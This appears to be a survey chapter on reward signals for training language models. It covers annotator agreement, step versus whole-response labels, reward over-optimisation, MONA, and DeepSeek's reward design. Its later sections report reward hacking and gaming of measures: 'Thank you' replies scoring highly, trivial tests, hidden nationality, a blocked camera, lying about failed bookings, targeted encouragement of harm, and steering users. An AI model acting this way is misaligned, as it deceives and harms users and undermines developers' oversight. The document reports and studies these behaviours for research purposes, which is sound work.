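Uesato and colleagues showed their annotators a mathematics problem, a model's solution and a human-written reference solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. To qualify, applicants had to find the right line in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 did. The researchers later dropped the work of four annotators who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time, along with problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous. This removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

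On the remaining problems that two people had labelled, the annotators agreed on the first wrong line 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Here it was 0.915, a slight overestimate because the researchers had used the same problems to decide whom to drop.

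Agreement was much weaker when the final answer was right. Two raters checked such solutions to measure trace error, and they agreed on whether the whole working was sound 87% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.34. These two figures imply that the raters would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because most of the solutions were sound. For the policy trained on final answers, with majority voting, the raters disagreed about three-quarters of the solutions that either had faulted.

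Uesato and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong answer often comes from a clear mistake, while an error in the working behind a right answer can be subtle. In one published case, an annotator rejected a solution because of a blank line, although the researchers considered the solution correct.

An annotator checking the reply about leaving a job has no wrong final answer to indicate that it contains a mistake, and no reference solution to compare it with. A career adviser's own reply could serve as a substitute, but a line that departs from the adviser's may be just as good, whereas in school arithmetic a line that contradicts the reference is nearly always wrong.

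### Experts in law, surgery and grammar

For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected sentence labels outside mathematics. Experts read model-written arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. They flagged sentences that were illogical, untrue, misleading or seriously flawed in some other way. Half the arguments defended the wrong answer to a two-option question.

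| Subject | Sentences | Judged sound | Disputed | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 268 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Evidence law | 254 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Lojban | 1,938 | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Surgery | 2,383 | 55% | 20% | 25% |

For surgery and Lojban, a sentence is disputed if only one of its two reviewers flagged it. Assuming both reviewers flagged sentences equally often, kappa is about 0.56 for surgery and 0.65 for Lojban. The law figures understate disagreement, because each sentence had three reviewers and counted as faulty if two of them flagged it.

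Experts can therefore label sentences fairly consistently outside mathematics, at least when each question has an official answer. They agree less about what is wrong with a faulty sentence. On undisputed legal sentences, a single lawyer gave the recorded verdict 90% of the time, but gave a matching reason for only 59% of the faulty sentences.

Recchia and colleagues found that faults in an argument were harder to identify when its conclusion was right. They had programmers assess arguments about whether a piece of code worked. An expert's description of the fault matched the recorded one 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning. Some of the arguments with right conclusions may have had several faults, or none that everyone would count as a fault.

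Comparing a flawed solution with a correct one doesn't always show where the first mistake is. For one set of science questions, Recchia and colleagues asked experts to make sure each flawed solution had a clear first error. A language model that saw both solutions named the same first error in 74% of cases, compared with 93% on a set of mathematical and technical problems.

### Which of two replies is better

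In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked three to five people to compare each pair of replies to a general request. Annotators graded each pair from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both replies. Agreement between annotators, measured by a kappa that gave large disagreements more weight, was 0.489, which the researchers call moderate.

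They then cleaned the data in three steps:

1. Keep the three most similar grades for each pair.
2. Discard the pair if those three grades still span more than two points.
3. Average the three grades, round to the nearest whole number, and discard the pair if the result is zero.

For a pair graded −3, −1, 2 and 3, the procedure removes the −3, then discards the pair because the remaining grades span four points. It discards a pair with grades of −1, −1 and 1 because their average, −0.33, rounds to zero. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 after the third. The final figure is weak evidence of how reliable people's preferences are, because the procedure keeps grades that agree and removes others. It also discards about three pairs in ten.

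Cleaning may still be worthwhile. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models trained on three older preference datasets scored at most 60% on difficult chat comparisons, where random guessing would score 50%. The same base model scored above 80% after training on the ratings that accompany these preferences.

Comparisons also show differences that separate marks don't. Annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of cases even when both had the same helpfulness mark out of five. But annotators may also favour the reply they read last. They preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, although this could instead be because stronger models wrote more of the second replies.

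The clear-steps rule assumes that people find whole replies easier to judge than steps. These agreement figures neither support nor refute that assumption, because the 0.489 comes from a graded scale with weighted disagreements, while the surgery and Lojban figures come from yes-or-no labels on text with many obvious errors. A fair test would have the same people label the same replies both as wholes and step by step.

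### Mistakes that careful readers miss

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because readers can overlook the same error. Recchia and colleagues gave clinicians 319 medical exam questions with long answers from a version of GPT-4, choosing the questions so that the model was wrong on 80% of them. The clinicians could search the web but couldn't see the answer key, and they spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

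They then compared a single clinician's verdicts with the combined judgement of the clinicians and the key, on the 222 questions where that judgement was reasonably secure. The clinician accepted 92% of the sound answers but recognised only 44% of the flawed ones. The clinician's explanation of the error matched the recorded one in 34% of the cases tested.

Clinicians learned partway through that the model did badly on such questions. After learning this, one clinician, who assessed all 319, agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians, as a group, showed no such change. Confident, detailed answers may therefore have swayed one expert, but the evidence for a general effect is weak.

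These questions were selected for the model's failures, so 44% isn't a typical detection rate, but it is a reason for caution about whole-response labels for advice that contains facts. A reader with less expertise and time than these clinicians could easily prefer the more fluent of two replies without noticing that it misstates a notice period. Marking each sentence might help by making the reader look at every claim, but someone would still have to know or look up the facts.

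### Noise in automatic step labels

Continuation labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*, avoid human oversight errors but introduce others. If a completer has a chance $q$ of recovering from a wrong line, the hard estimate from $N$ continuations labels that line correct with probability

$$1-(1-q)^N .$$

If the completer's chance of success from a wrong line, $q$, is one in eight, that line gets a "correct" label 41% of the time with four continuations, 66% with eight and 88% with sixteen. More continuations make the soft estimate more precise, reducing its typical random error from 0.12 with eight to 0.06 with 32, but it still measures only the completer's chance of success.

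Models that judge a step directly don't need continuations. Xu and colleagues built NVProcessBench, a test of such judges, from the records of search agents. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, a large general model, each scored every step. The researchers dropped cases where the two scores differed by more than 0.4, about 15% of the data, and reviewed smaller disagreements by hand. They labelled steps good if they scored above the average of 0.652 and bad if they scored below it. They then sampled 2,000 search records, half with right final answers and half with wrong ones.

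The labels are nearly balanced, with 970 good and 1,030 bad, so a judge that always answered "bad" would score 51.5%. The purpose-built judge (61.3%) and the 8-billion-parameter model it started from (59.0%), both reported earlier, score higher than that, as does a Bradley-Terry preference model designed for whole answers (55.9%). With 2,000 examples, random error is about one percentage point, so all three judges do better than the baseline by more than chance would explain, but not by much.

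Two judges scored far below chance. ThinkPRM, a generative judge trained for reasoning tasks, got 24.2%, and Qwen3-235B got 11.6%. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3-235B frequently answered the user's question instead of judging the step. It had also helped label the benchmark, so its low score probably reflects how it responded to the test instructions more than how well it can assess a search.

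The labels limit what these scores can show. A step scored 0.66 counts as good and one scored 0.64 as bad, so some of the purpose-built judge's errors may reflect only an arbitrary cutoff. Its training labels came from the same two-model procedure, which could help it reproduce that procedure's tendencies. In Recchia and colleagues' data, where human experts marked the sentences, the experts had a large lead over language models from 2024 and early 2025 in Lojban, but not in law or surgery. How well a model labels steps seems to depend heavily on the subject.

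### Models choosing between stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models against human choices between stories, which have no checkable answers. In each of its 1,133 test items, the model must pick the story people preferred from four written for the same premise, so random guessing would score 25%.

The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. The best of eight dedicated reward models scored 49.7%, while four scored below 25%, the lowest at 14.9%. These reward models scored every story, unlike the search judges that failed to give a verdict, so a result this far below chance means that the model tended to give higher scores to stories that people had ranked lower.

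"Human choice" covers three procedures here. For 509 items, a person wrote one of the stories, and Xia and colleagues assumed it was the best. Annotators only had to confirm this, and the researchers dropped another 91 items where the annotators were unsure. For the other 624 items, four language models first ranked the stories. Annotators made their own full ranking only for the 230 items on which the models disagreed strongly. For the remaining 394, they checked the models' combined ranking, which was kept if they couldn't decide.

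One automatic scoring method, which uses a language model as the judge, picked the preferred story 94% of the time when models had written all four stories, but only 54% of the time when a person had written the preferred one. Models may score human writing too low, and Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models generally did worse when the preferred story was human-written. But the 94% could also partly reflect agreement between the judge and the models that proposed the rankings.

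Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories and reached 75.0%. An earlier attempt, which used original human stories as the winners and model-written ones as the losers, scored below 30%. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned superficial differences between human and model language, which would mean that a reward model can learn the wrong features even when the labels correctly identify the better story.

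### Right verdicts with poor reasons

A generative judge can also pick the better reply for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares judges' written critiques with human critiques of the same replies. The rate of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. In mathematics, invalid working rarely led to a right answer, but a judge choosing between two replies can easily be right by luck.

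In one example, the judge and the human critic prefer the same answer about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge because it is better organised and the critic because the other answer contains historical errors. Training on the verdict alone would reinforce the judge's attention to organisation.

The paper's remedy is to reward the judge's critique as well as its verdict. A language model extracts the main points from the judge's critique and the human critique, then measures their overlap. The judge gets a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if the overlap exceeds 0.5. Two judge models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, improved more with this reward than with a reward for the verdict alone.

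Here a human critique serves as the reference solution. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73% of the time unaided, and 92% when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the figure rose from 49% to 86%. The sample is small, and a critique that raises a valid point the person didn't mention can count as flawed. But people can write a short account of what is wrong with a reply for advice and fiction.

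Whether written reasons improve a judge seems to depend on how developers use them. Wang and colleagues collected reasons along with preferences and trained a judge to write similar reasons before its verdict. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a judge trained to give only the verdict. Imitating human reasons didn't help in that experiment, but grading the judge's own reasons against human ones did help in the other. The two studies used different models and tests, so the contrast is only suggestive.

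### What a label costs

Xia and colleagues spent about $10,000 on annotation and on building and running the annotation platform. That comes to roughly $9 for each of the 1,133 finished test items, although the money also paid for work on items they discarded. Checking a proposed ranking took people about 30% less time than producing one.

Step labels in mathematics take fewer human judgements than their number suggests. Uesato and colleagues' annotators decided only where the first mistake in each solution was, and a convention for labelling the lines before and after it turned that decision into an average of 6.3 labels. For the job reply, a reader would have to judge each of the four lines separately. Each preference comparison that Wang and colleagues kept took roughly four to seven human judgements, because three to five annotators judged each pair and three pairs in ten were discarded.

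Labelling time may depend more on the amount of checking than on whether people label steps or whole responses. Wu and colleagues' annotators spent about six minutes per question marking errors, no longer than they spent comparing whole answers, whereas the clinicians needed almost half an hour to assess one whole answer. Using a model as the labeller costs far less, but checking its labels may still require an answer key, a human critique or an expert's spot checks.

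### Noise and real disagreement

Some disagreement between annotators comes from slips of attention, and a majority vote over more labels reduces the resulting errors. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that most annotators share. If a fluent style leads most readers to miss the same factual error, adding annotators makes the majority more likely to miss it.

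Other disagreements come from differences in taste rather than error. Suppose 60% of readers think the job reply's opening line is kind, and 40% think it is unfair to the employer. A panel of 101 such readers, deciding by majority vote, would label the line acceptable about 98% of the time. The label would look very reliable, yet 40% of readers would still object to the line. Pooled comparisons of whole replies hide conflicting tastes in the same way.

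Such disputes also occur in expert fields. One Lojban reviewer objected to 18 questions, saying that both options broke a rule of sentence construction. The other replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking that rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. For 97 of the medical questions, neither clinician gave the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues couldn't tell whether the questions were hard, the key was wrong, or the mostly British-based clinicians followed different standards from those of the American exam.

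A kappa value doesn't separate these causes of disagreement. Asking the same person again after a few weeks would give some idea of the noise, since a slip is less likely to recur than a settled opinion. Letting annotators read each other's reasons would also help, because someone who missed a false statement will usually accept the correction, while someone who values candour over warmth probably won't change their mind. The cleaning procedure for HelpSteer2 discards both kinds of disagreement. This makes the labels more consistent, but the reward model learns little from the replies that divide readers most.

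## How each signal is gamed, and what it does to behaviour

A reward model can rank most replies correctly and still overrate a few. Those few matter more in training because the policy moves toward whatever scores highly. Preference models tend to fail gradually, while step scores can fail within a few dozen updates.

### When a preference model's score stops tracking quality

To measure the failure, researchers need to compare the learned reward with a true one, but collecting human judgements at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They took 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions and labelled the response with the higher score in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million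 to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one.

The smaller model's score kept rising, but the larger model's score rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage where raising the measured reward lowers the true reward.

Gao and colleagues relate the true reward to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The divergence is zero when both give every response the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. They found

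$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the curve looks like this:

| Candidates to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 148 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
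| 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Choosing among 22,000 candidates is hardly better than choosing among six, even though the preference model gives the winner a much higher score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Larger preference models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models did barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. A penalty for moving away from the original policy, like the one in GRPO, had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

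Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. Suppose a preference score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. A reply that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better in quality, and the other point is noise. Noise of this kind halves the expected improvement but never reverses it, so something else must make the best-scoring replies worse. One possible cause is a feature that goes with quality in ordinary replies but not in extreme ones. For example, a fuller reply to the job question is often better, but too many reassurances make the advice hard to find.

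Pan and colleagues point out that as the policy changes, its text becomes less like the reward model's training examples, so the reward model has to extrapolate. They list length bias and sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, among the problems reward designers face.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fitted methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences were used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

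Both experiments are limited by their use of a stand-in for human judgement. If the stand-in and the smaller model both overrate long replies, longer replies will look like real progress. The stand-in used by Gao and colleagues was also always consistent, whereas human annotators often disagree. Their curve is good evidence that over-optimisation happens, but a developer can't use it to predict when people would start to dislike a policy's replies.

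### Why adding up step scores rewards easy steps

Summed step scores reward extra lines and lines that are easy to get right. Suppose one attempt at a problem has ten easy remarks that restate the question and announce what comes next, while two other attempts have three useful lines each.

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy remarks | 0.9 each | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| Three useful lines | 0.95, 0.93, 0.95 | 2.83 | 0.93 |
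| Three useful lines, one of them difficult | 0.95, 0.80, 0.95 | 2.70 | 0.80 |

Under a sum, the remarks score far higher than both useful attempts. Under the minimum, extra lines don't raise the score, and the first useful attempt scores highest. But the remarks still score higher than the attempt with a difficult line, because the minimum doesn't remove the advantage of avoiding hard steps.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules in training. They trained a PRM on the human step labels released by Lightman and colleagues, then used it to reward policies on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached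 49.3%. A policy trained only on checked answers reached 48.3%, and on one benchmark it needed about three times as many training steps to match the PRM-trained policy's accuracy.

To use the minimum without rewriting the training algorithm, Cheng and colleagues reweight the scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i .$$

A low-scoring line gets a large weight, especially when $T$ is small. The paper sets $T$ to 0.1. The baker's faulty third line scores 0.4 and the others score 0.9 or more, so the third line gets 98% of the weight. The reweighted scores from any line onward then add up to roughly the worst score still to come, except that lines after the worst one get almost no credit.

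The policy trained on summed scores learned to write preliminary thinking and leave out the solution, rather than pad its solutions with extra arithmetic. One published attempt has three preliminary lines followed by six lines of solution, some of them wrong. Summing gives the preliminary lines credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82 and the first wrong line −1.07, before any baseline is applied. Training therefore makes the preliminary lines more likely and the attempted solution less likely. Using the minimum instead of the sum gives every line a negative credit, the largest being −0.32 for the first wrong line.

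### A high score for "Thank you"

Using the minimum step score only delayed the gaming. Around training step 270, the policy trained on PRM scores alone began earning rewards for irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or for writing nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their PRM-only runs. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. In another version, the training baseline penalised responses with more steps, so the policy learned to put everything into one very long step.

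The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the policy, before the gaming began. Without known answers to test against, a developer might keep a later, worse version because its reward was higher.

Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. Most of the gain over the PRM alone came from AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The mixture also beat the PRM alone on two other starting models, by 2 and 3 points, so the advantage probably isn't due to chance on AMC23.

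Answer checks can also be gamed. In a run that combined them with doubled PRM scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses that the checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five steps. Neither reward detected the repetition, because the checker checked only the answer and the PRM's training examples contained nothing like it.

For the job reply, people could judge some complete replies in place of the answer checks, and any reader would see that "Thank you" isn't advice. A preference model scores the finished reply, so it can penalise an omission that isn't visible in any single step.

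### Changing the user instead of the reply

A policy can also earn more reward by influencing the person who supplies it. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly, learns to maximise their total satisfaction, and might steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues also cite *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by the research organisation Ought, for the concern that optimising outcomes can produce strategies that people struggle to understand.

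Suppose a user rates each of five turns from 0 to 1. If the policy opens frankly, the user rates every turn 0.6. If it first persuades the user that friends and colleagues can't be trusted on the subject, that turn gets 0.5, but the user becomes more dependent and rates each of the next four turns 0.9. The totals are 3.0 and 4.1, so training on total satisfaction favours the manipulation. If the reward for each turn is only that turn's rating, training favours the frank opening, which gets 0.6 rather than 0.5.

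This protection requires both a rating at every turn and a training algorithm that keeps later ratings from counting toward the first turn. PPO normally credits an action with later rewards as well as its own, which brings back the totals of 3.0 and 4.1. With both in place, the policy might still influence the user by accident, but training would not reward it for the later benefits.

Developers could instead look for manipulation and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for manipulation developers can detect, and that a gradual change in someone's preferences is hard to measure.

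The argument also applies when the step is a whole turn rather than a single line of a reply. A preference model that scores each turn when the policy writes it meets the condition, as long as the scores of later turns don't count towards the reward for earlier ones. *CollabLLM* doesn't meet it, because it rewards a turn according to the simulated conversation that follows.

### Testing what happens when later rewards don't count

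Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of counting later rewards toward an action, MONA maximises

$$r^{I} + r^{A},$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

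In each of three tasks, the two methods for training policies used the same rewards but differed in whether rewards from later steps counted toward earlier ones.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests, and code that passed them but did badly on hidden tests | Lower measured reward, but better code on the hidden tests |
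| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Nationality hidden in the tone of the summary | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | A blocked camera and two boxes in the hole | One box in the hole |

In the programming task, a language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, so the policy could make its second step easier by writing simple tests in its first. Farquhar and colleagues prompted the policy to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they warn that this may have affected what it learned. The pattern held on average over ten runs of each method.

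The data for the loan task was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 got a favourable summary, while an otherwise identical English applicant got one that stressed how little money was left. Changing the nationality on the application made the ordinarily trained policy much less accurate. The MONA policy was unaffected and scored about as well as a policy can without using nationality.

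A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, but the penalty seems to have made little difference. In one run, the monitor accidentally rewarded mentions instead, and the policy still hid the information. The researchers think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The result is therefore good evidence of coordination between the two steps, but not of a penalty teaching a model to hide information.

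In the box task, which allowed longer plans, the policy became more likely to block the camera as the researchers let more future steps count. Noisier approval made it harder for a short-sighted policy to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon let the policy perform well without blocking the camera. In a fourth setting, a series of auctions, ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so this setting gave no evidence that MONA prevents collusion.

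Approval has to be based on a forecast of a step's consequences rather than on the observed result. When Farquhar and colleagues scored the loan summary by letting a fixed model make the decision and then checking the result, nationality reappeared in the summary because the policy had learned to influence that model. Continuation scores, including those in *Math-Shepherd* and *CollabLLM*, have this drawback when the policy can influence the model or simulated user that continues the attempt. They give a developer more information about a step's consequences, but they also reward the policy for whatever produces those consequences.

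### Strategies that judges don't understand

Step approval gives a policy little incentive to learn a strategy whose value its judges can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move would be hard to teach with MONA, because experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. Uesato and colleagues make a similar point about designing computer chips, where developers can measure power use and area but would need detailed expertise to judge each design decision.

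MONA can train a policy to do more than imitate an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do from the next situation, the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval is based on the best possible policy instead, the resulting policy earns as much as ordinary training could achieve. But human overseers may not be able to give such accurate approval, and MONA normally earns less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered low-risk enough for developers to monitor and correct.

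In Go, the rules determine whether an unfamiliar strategy worked. With career advice, a higher satisfaction score could mean that the policy found better advice or that it found a way to influence the user. Giving up strategies that no judge understands is therefore a smaller loss when the final score is unreliable, but it is still a loss. For example, an editor who approves a novel one page at a time might cut a detail in chapter two that makes sense only in the last chapter.

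MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a policy could write code that recognises the expected tests and returns their answers. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the job reply, that unit is probably the whole reply.

### Training on simulated user feedback

A single reply is often enough to exploit a user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They built four settings:

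- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful urge and liked replies that encouraged it.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and users disliked hearing about the error.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they tried it, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
- In political discussions, users liked agreement.

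Within a few rounds of training, the policy encouraged harmful behaviour, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out risks and agreed with extreme opinions. In the therapy setting, even when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the policy learned to recognise them from their descriptions, encouraged harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with the rest. That policy scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

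Adding safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training set in some runs, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy began to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which was harder for the filtering model to detect as a problem.

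The experiment is only a partial test of the tampering argument. Therapy and political conversations lasted one turn, so the policy was rewarded directly for the harmful reply, and ignoring later rewards would not have changed that. The advice setting comes closest to testing the argument, because persuading the user led to better ratings later, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that its feedback was unrealistic. When they tried training over as many as ten turns, it became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns.

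The users were simulated too, so the results don't measure how often real products cause harm, though developers have also seen flattery in a released product. The results do show why the source of feedback matters. A policy can learn from what users disclose and adapt to each one. It usually has no information about the paid annotator who will compare its replies, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. A preference model trained on outside annotators' comparisons therefore leaves less room for targeted manipulation than direct user ratings do, even if both score whole replies.

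### Rewarding reasoning and rewarding actions

Many models write private reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they reply or act. Developers can read it for signs of what the model is doing. Rewarding this reasoning for looking acceptable may make it less informative, because the model can learn to change what it writes without changing what it does. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show the chain of thought to automated graders during reinforcement learning.

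This need not conflict with the safety case for judging steps, because the steps don't have to be private reasoning. A judge can score an agent's tool calls or the turns of a conversation without seeing the chain of thought. It can also score a tutor's worked solution this way. Mistakes in the solution should count because the pupil will read it as part of the finished product.

Private reasoning can be dishonest even when it isn't part of the reward. Williams and colleagues trained their policies without a chain of thought, then asked a therapy model to reason before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so rewarding the replies had been enough to distort the reasoning. They examined these texts qualitatively. Uesato and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match its internal computation.

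Some actions are also hard to judge without knowing the reason for them. A search agent's odd query may be a mistake or a clever way around a missing source. Farquhar and colleagues suggest letting an agent explain an action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this can make cheating within a single step more likely. An explanation written for the judge would keep the agent's private reasoning out of the reward, but the policy could then gain by making its explanations more persuasive instead of choosing better actions.

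## What developers report from products and large training runs

Many of the experiments described so far used small models, a few thousand prompts and other models as judges. Companies that train large models make the same choices with real users, and some publish accounts of the results, though they choose which failures to describe. These accounts can show that a method works at full scale, or that it fails in a way that small experiments had not revealed. They usually can't show which change was responsible, because a company preparing a release tends to change the data, the rewards and the training schedule together.

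### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. The company first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic, using GRPO with rewards based on program checks of accuracy and format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

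Early in the project they had also tried process reward models. They give three reasons for abandoning them:

1. It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale.
3. The policy learns to exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes computation and complicates the whole process.

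They still consider PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and they warn that their failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work. They give no figures for these attempts, so readers can't tell how small the benefit was, or whether taking the minimum step score, which fixed PRM training for Cheng and colleagues, would have changed the result.

The first two reasons apply even more strongly to the reply about leaving a job. The third also applies to learned rewards for whole responses. Guo and colleagues support it by citing Gao and colleagues, whose preference models scored whole responses, and they avoided learned outcome models in their reasoning tasks for the same reason. DeepSeek mainly chose program checks over learned judges. For a task that no program can check, the third reason counts against a preference model as much as against a PRM.

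A related attempt by Guo and colleagues, using Monte Carlo tree search, also failed. This method builds an answer piece by piece while a value model estimates how promising each partial answer is. They say it can improve answers when the value model has already been trained, but they could not get the policy and the value model to keep improving each other, partly because a value model that judges small pieces of text is hard to train.

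### Rewarding the summary but not the reasoning

The released model, DeepSeek-R1, also had to write and hold conversations, so DeepSeek needed learned rewards. Each response consists of reasoning followed by a final summary. The helpfulness reward covered only the summary, because Guo and colleagues wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward covered both parts, since harmful content can appear in either.

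A reward can therefore cover a section of the response without scoring individual steps. The choice of section also affects how training changes the reasoning. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward puts direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI says it avoids such pressure by hiding the chain of thought from its automated graders. DeepSeek also rewarded the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the text easier to read.

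The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. These precautions reduce position and length bias, but the labels still all come from one model.

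DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. When the team used them for more steps, it saw signs of reward hacking. The helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. A developer who trains a model mainly for advice could also use tests with checkable answers to look for such problems, but these tests would reveal only a loss of reasoning ability and could miss increasingly flattering advice.

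During the final stage, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. That stage also included reasoning problems and general instructions, so the gains can't all be attributed to the preference reward. The researchers used Arena-Hard's prompt format to collect their preference labels, which may have helped on that benchmark in particular. Human votes are better evidence of the finished model's quality. In January 2025, the model tied for first place in the style-corrected ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on such votes.

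DeepSeek relied heavily on imitation for creative writing and open-ended questions. About 200,000 of its supervised examples were for non-reasoning tasks. Guo and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning as an open problem for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing.

### Sorting tasks before scoring them

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent recipe, for a 10-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. StepFun, the model's developer, divides tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable ones and uses different rewards for each type.

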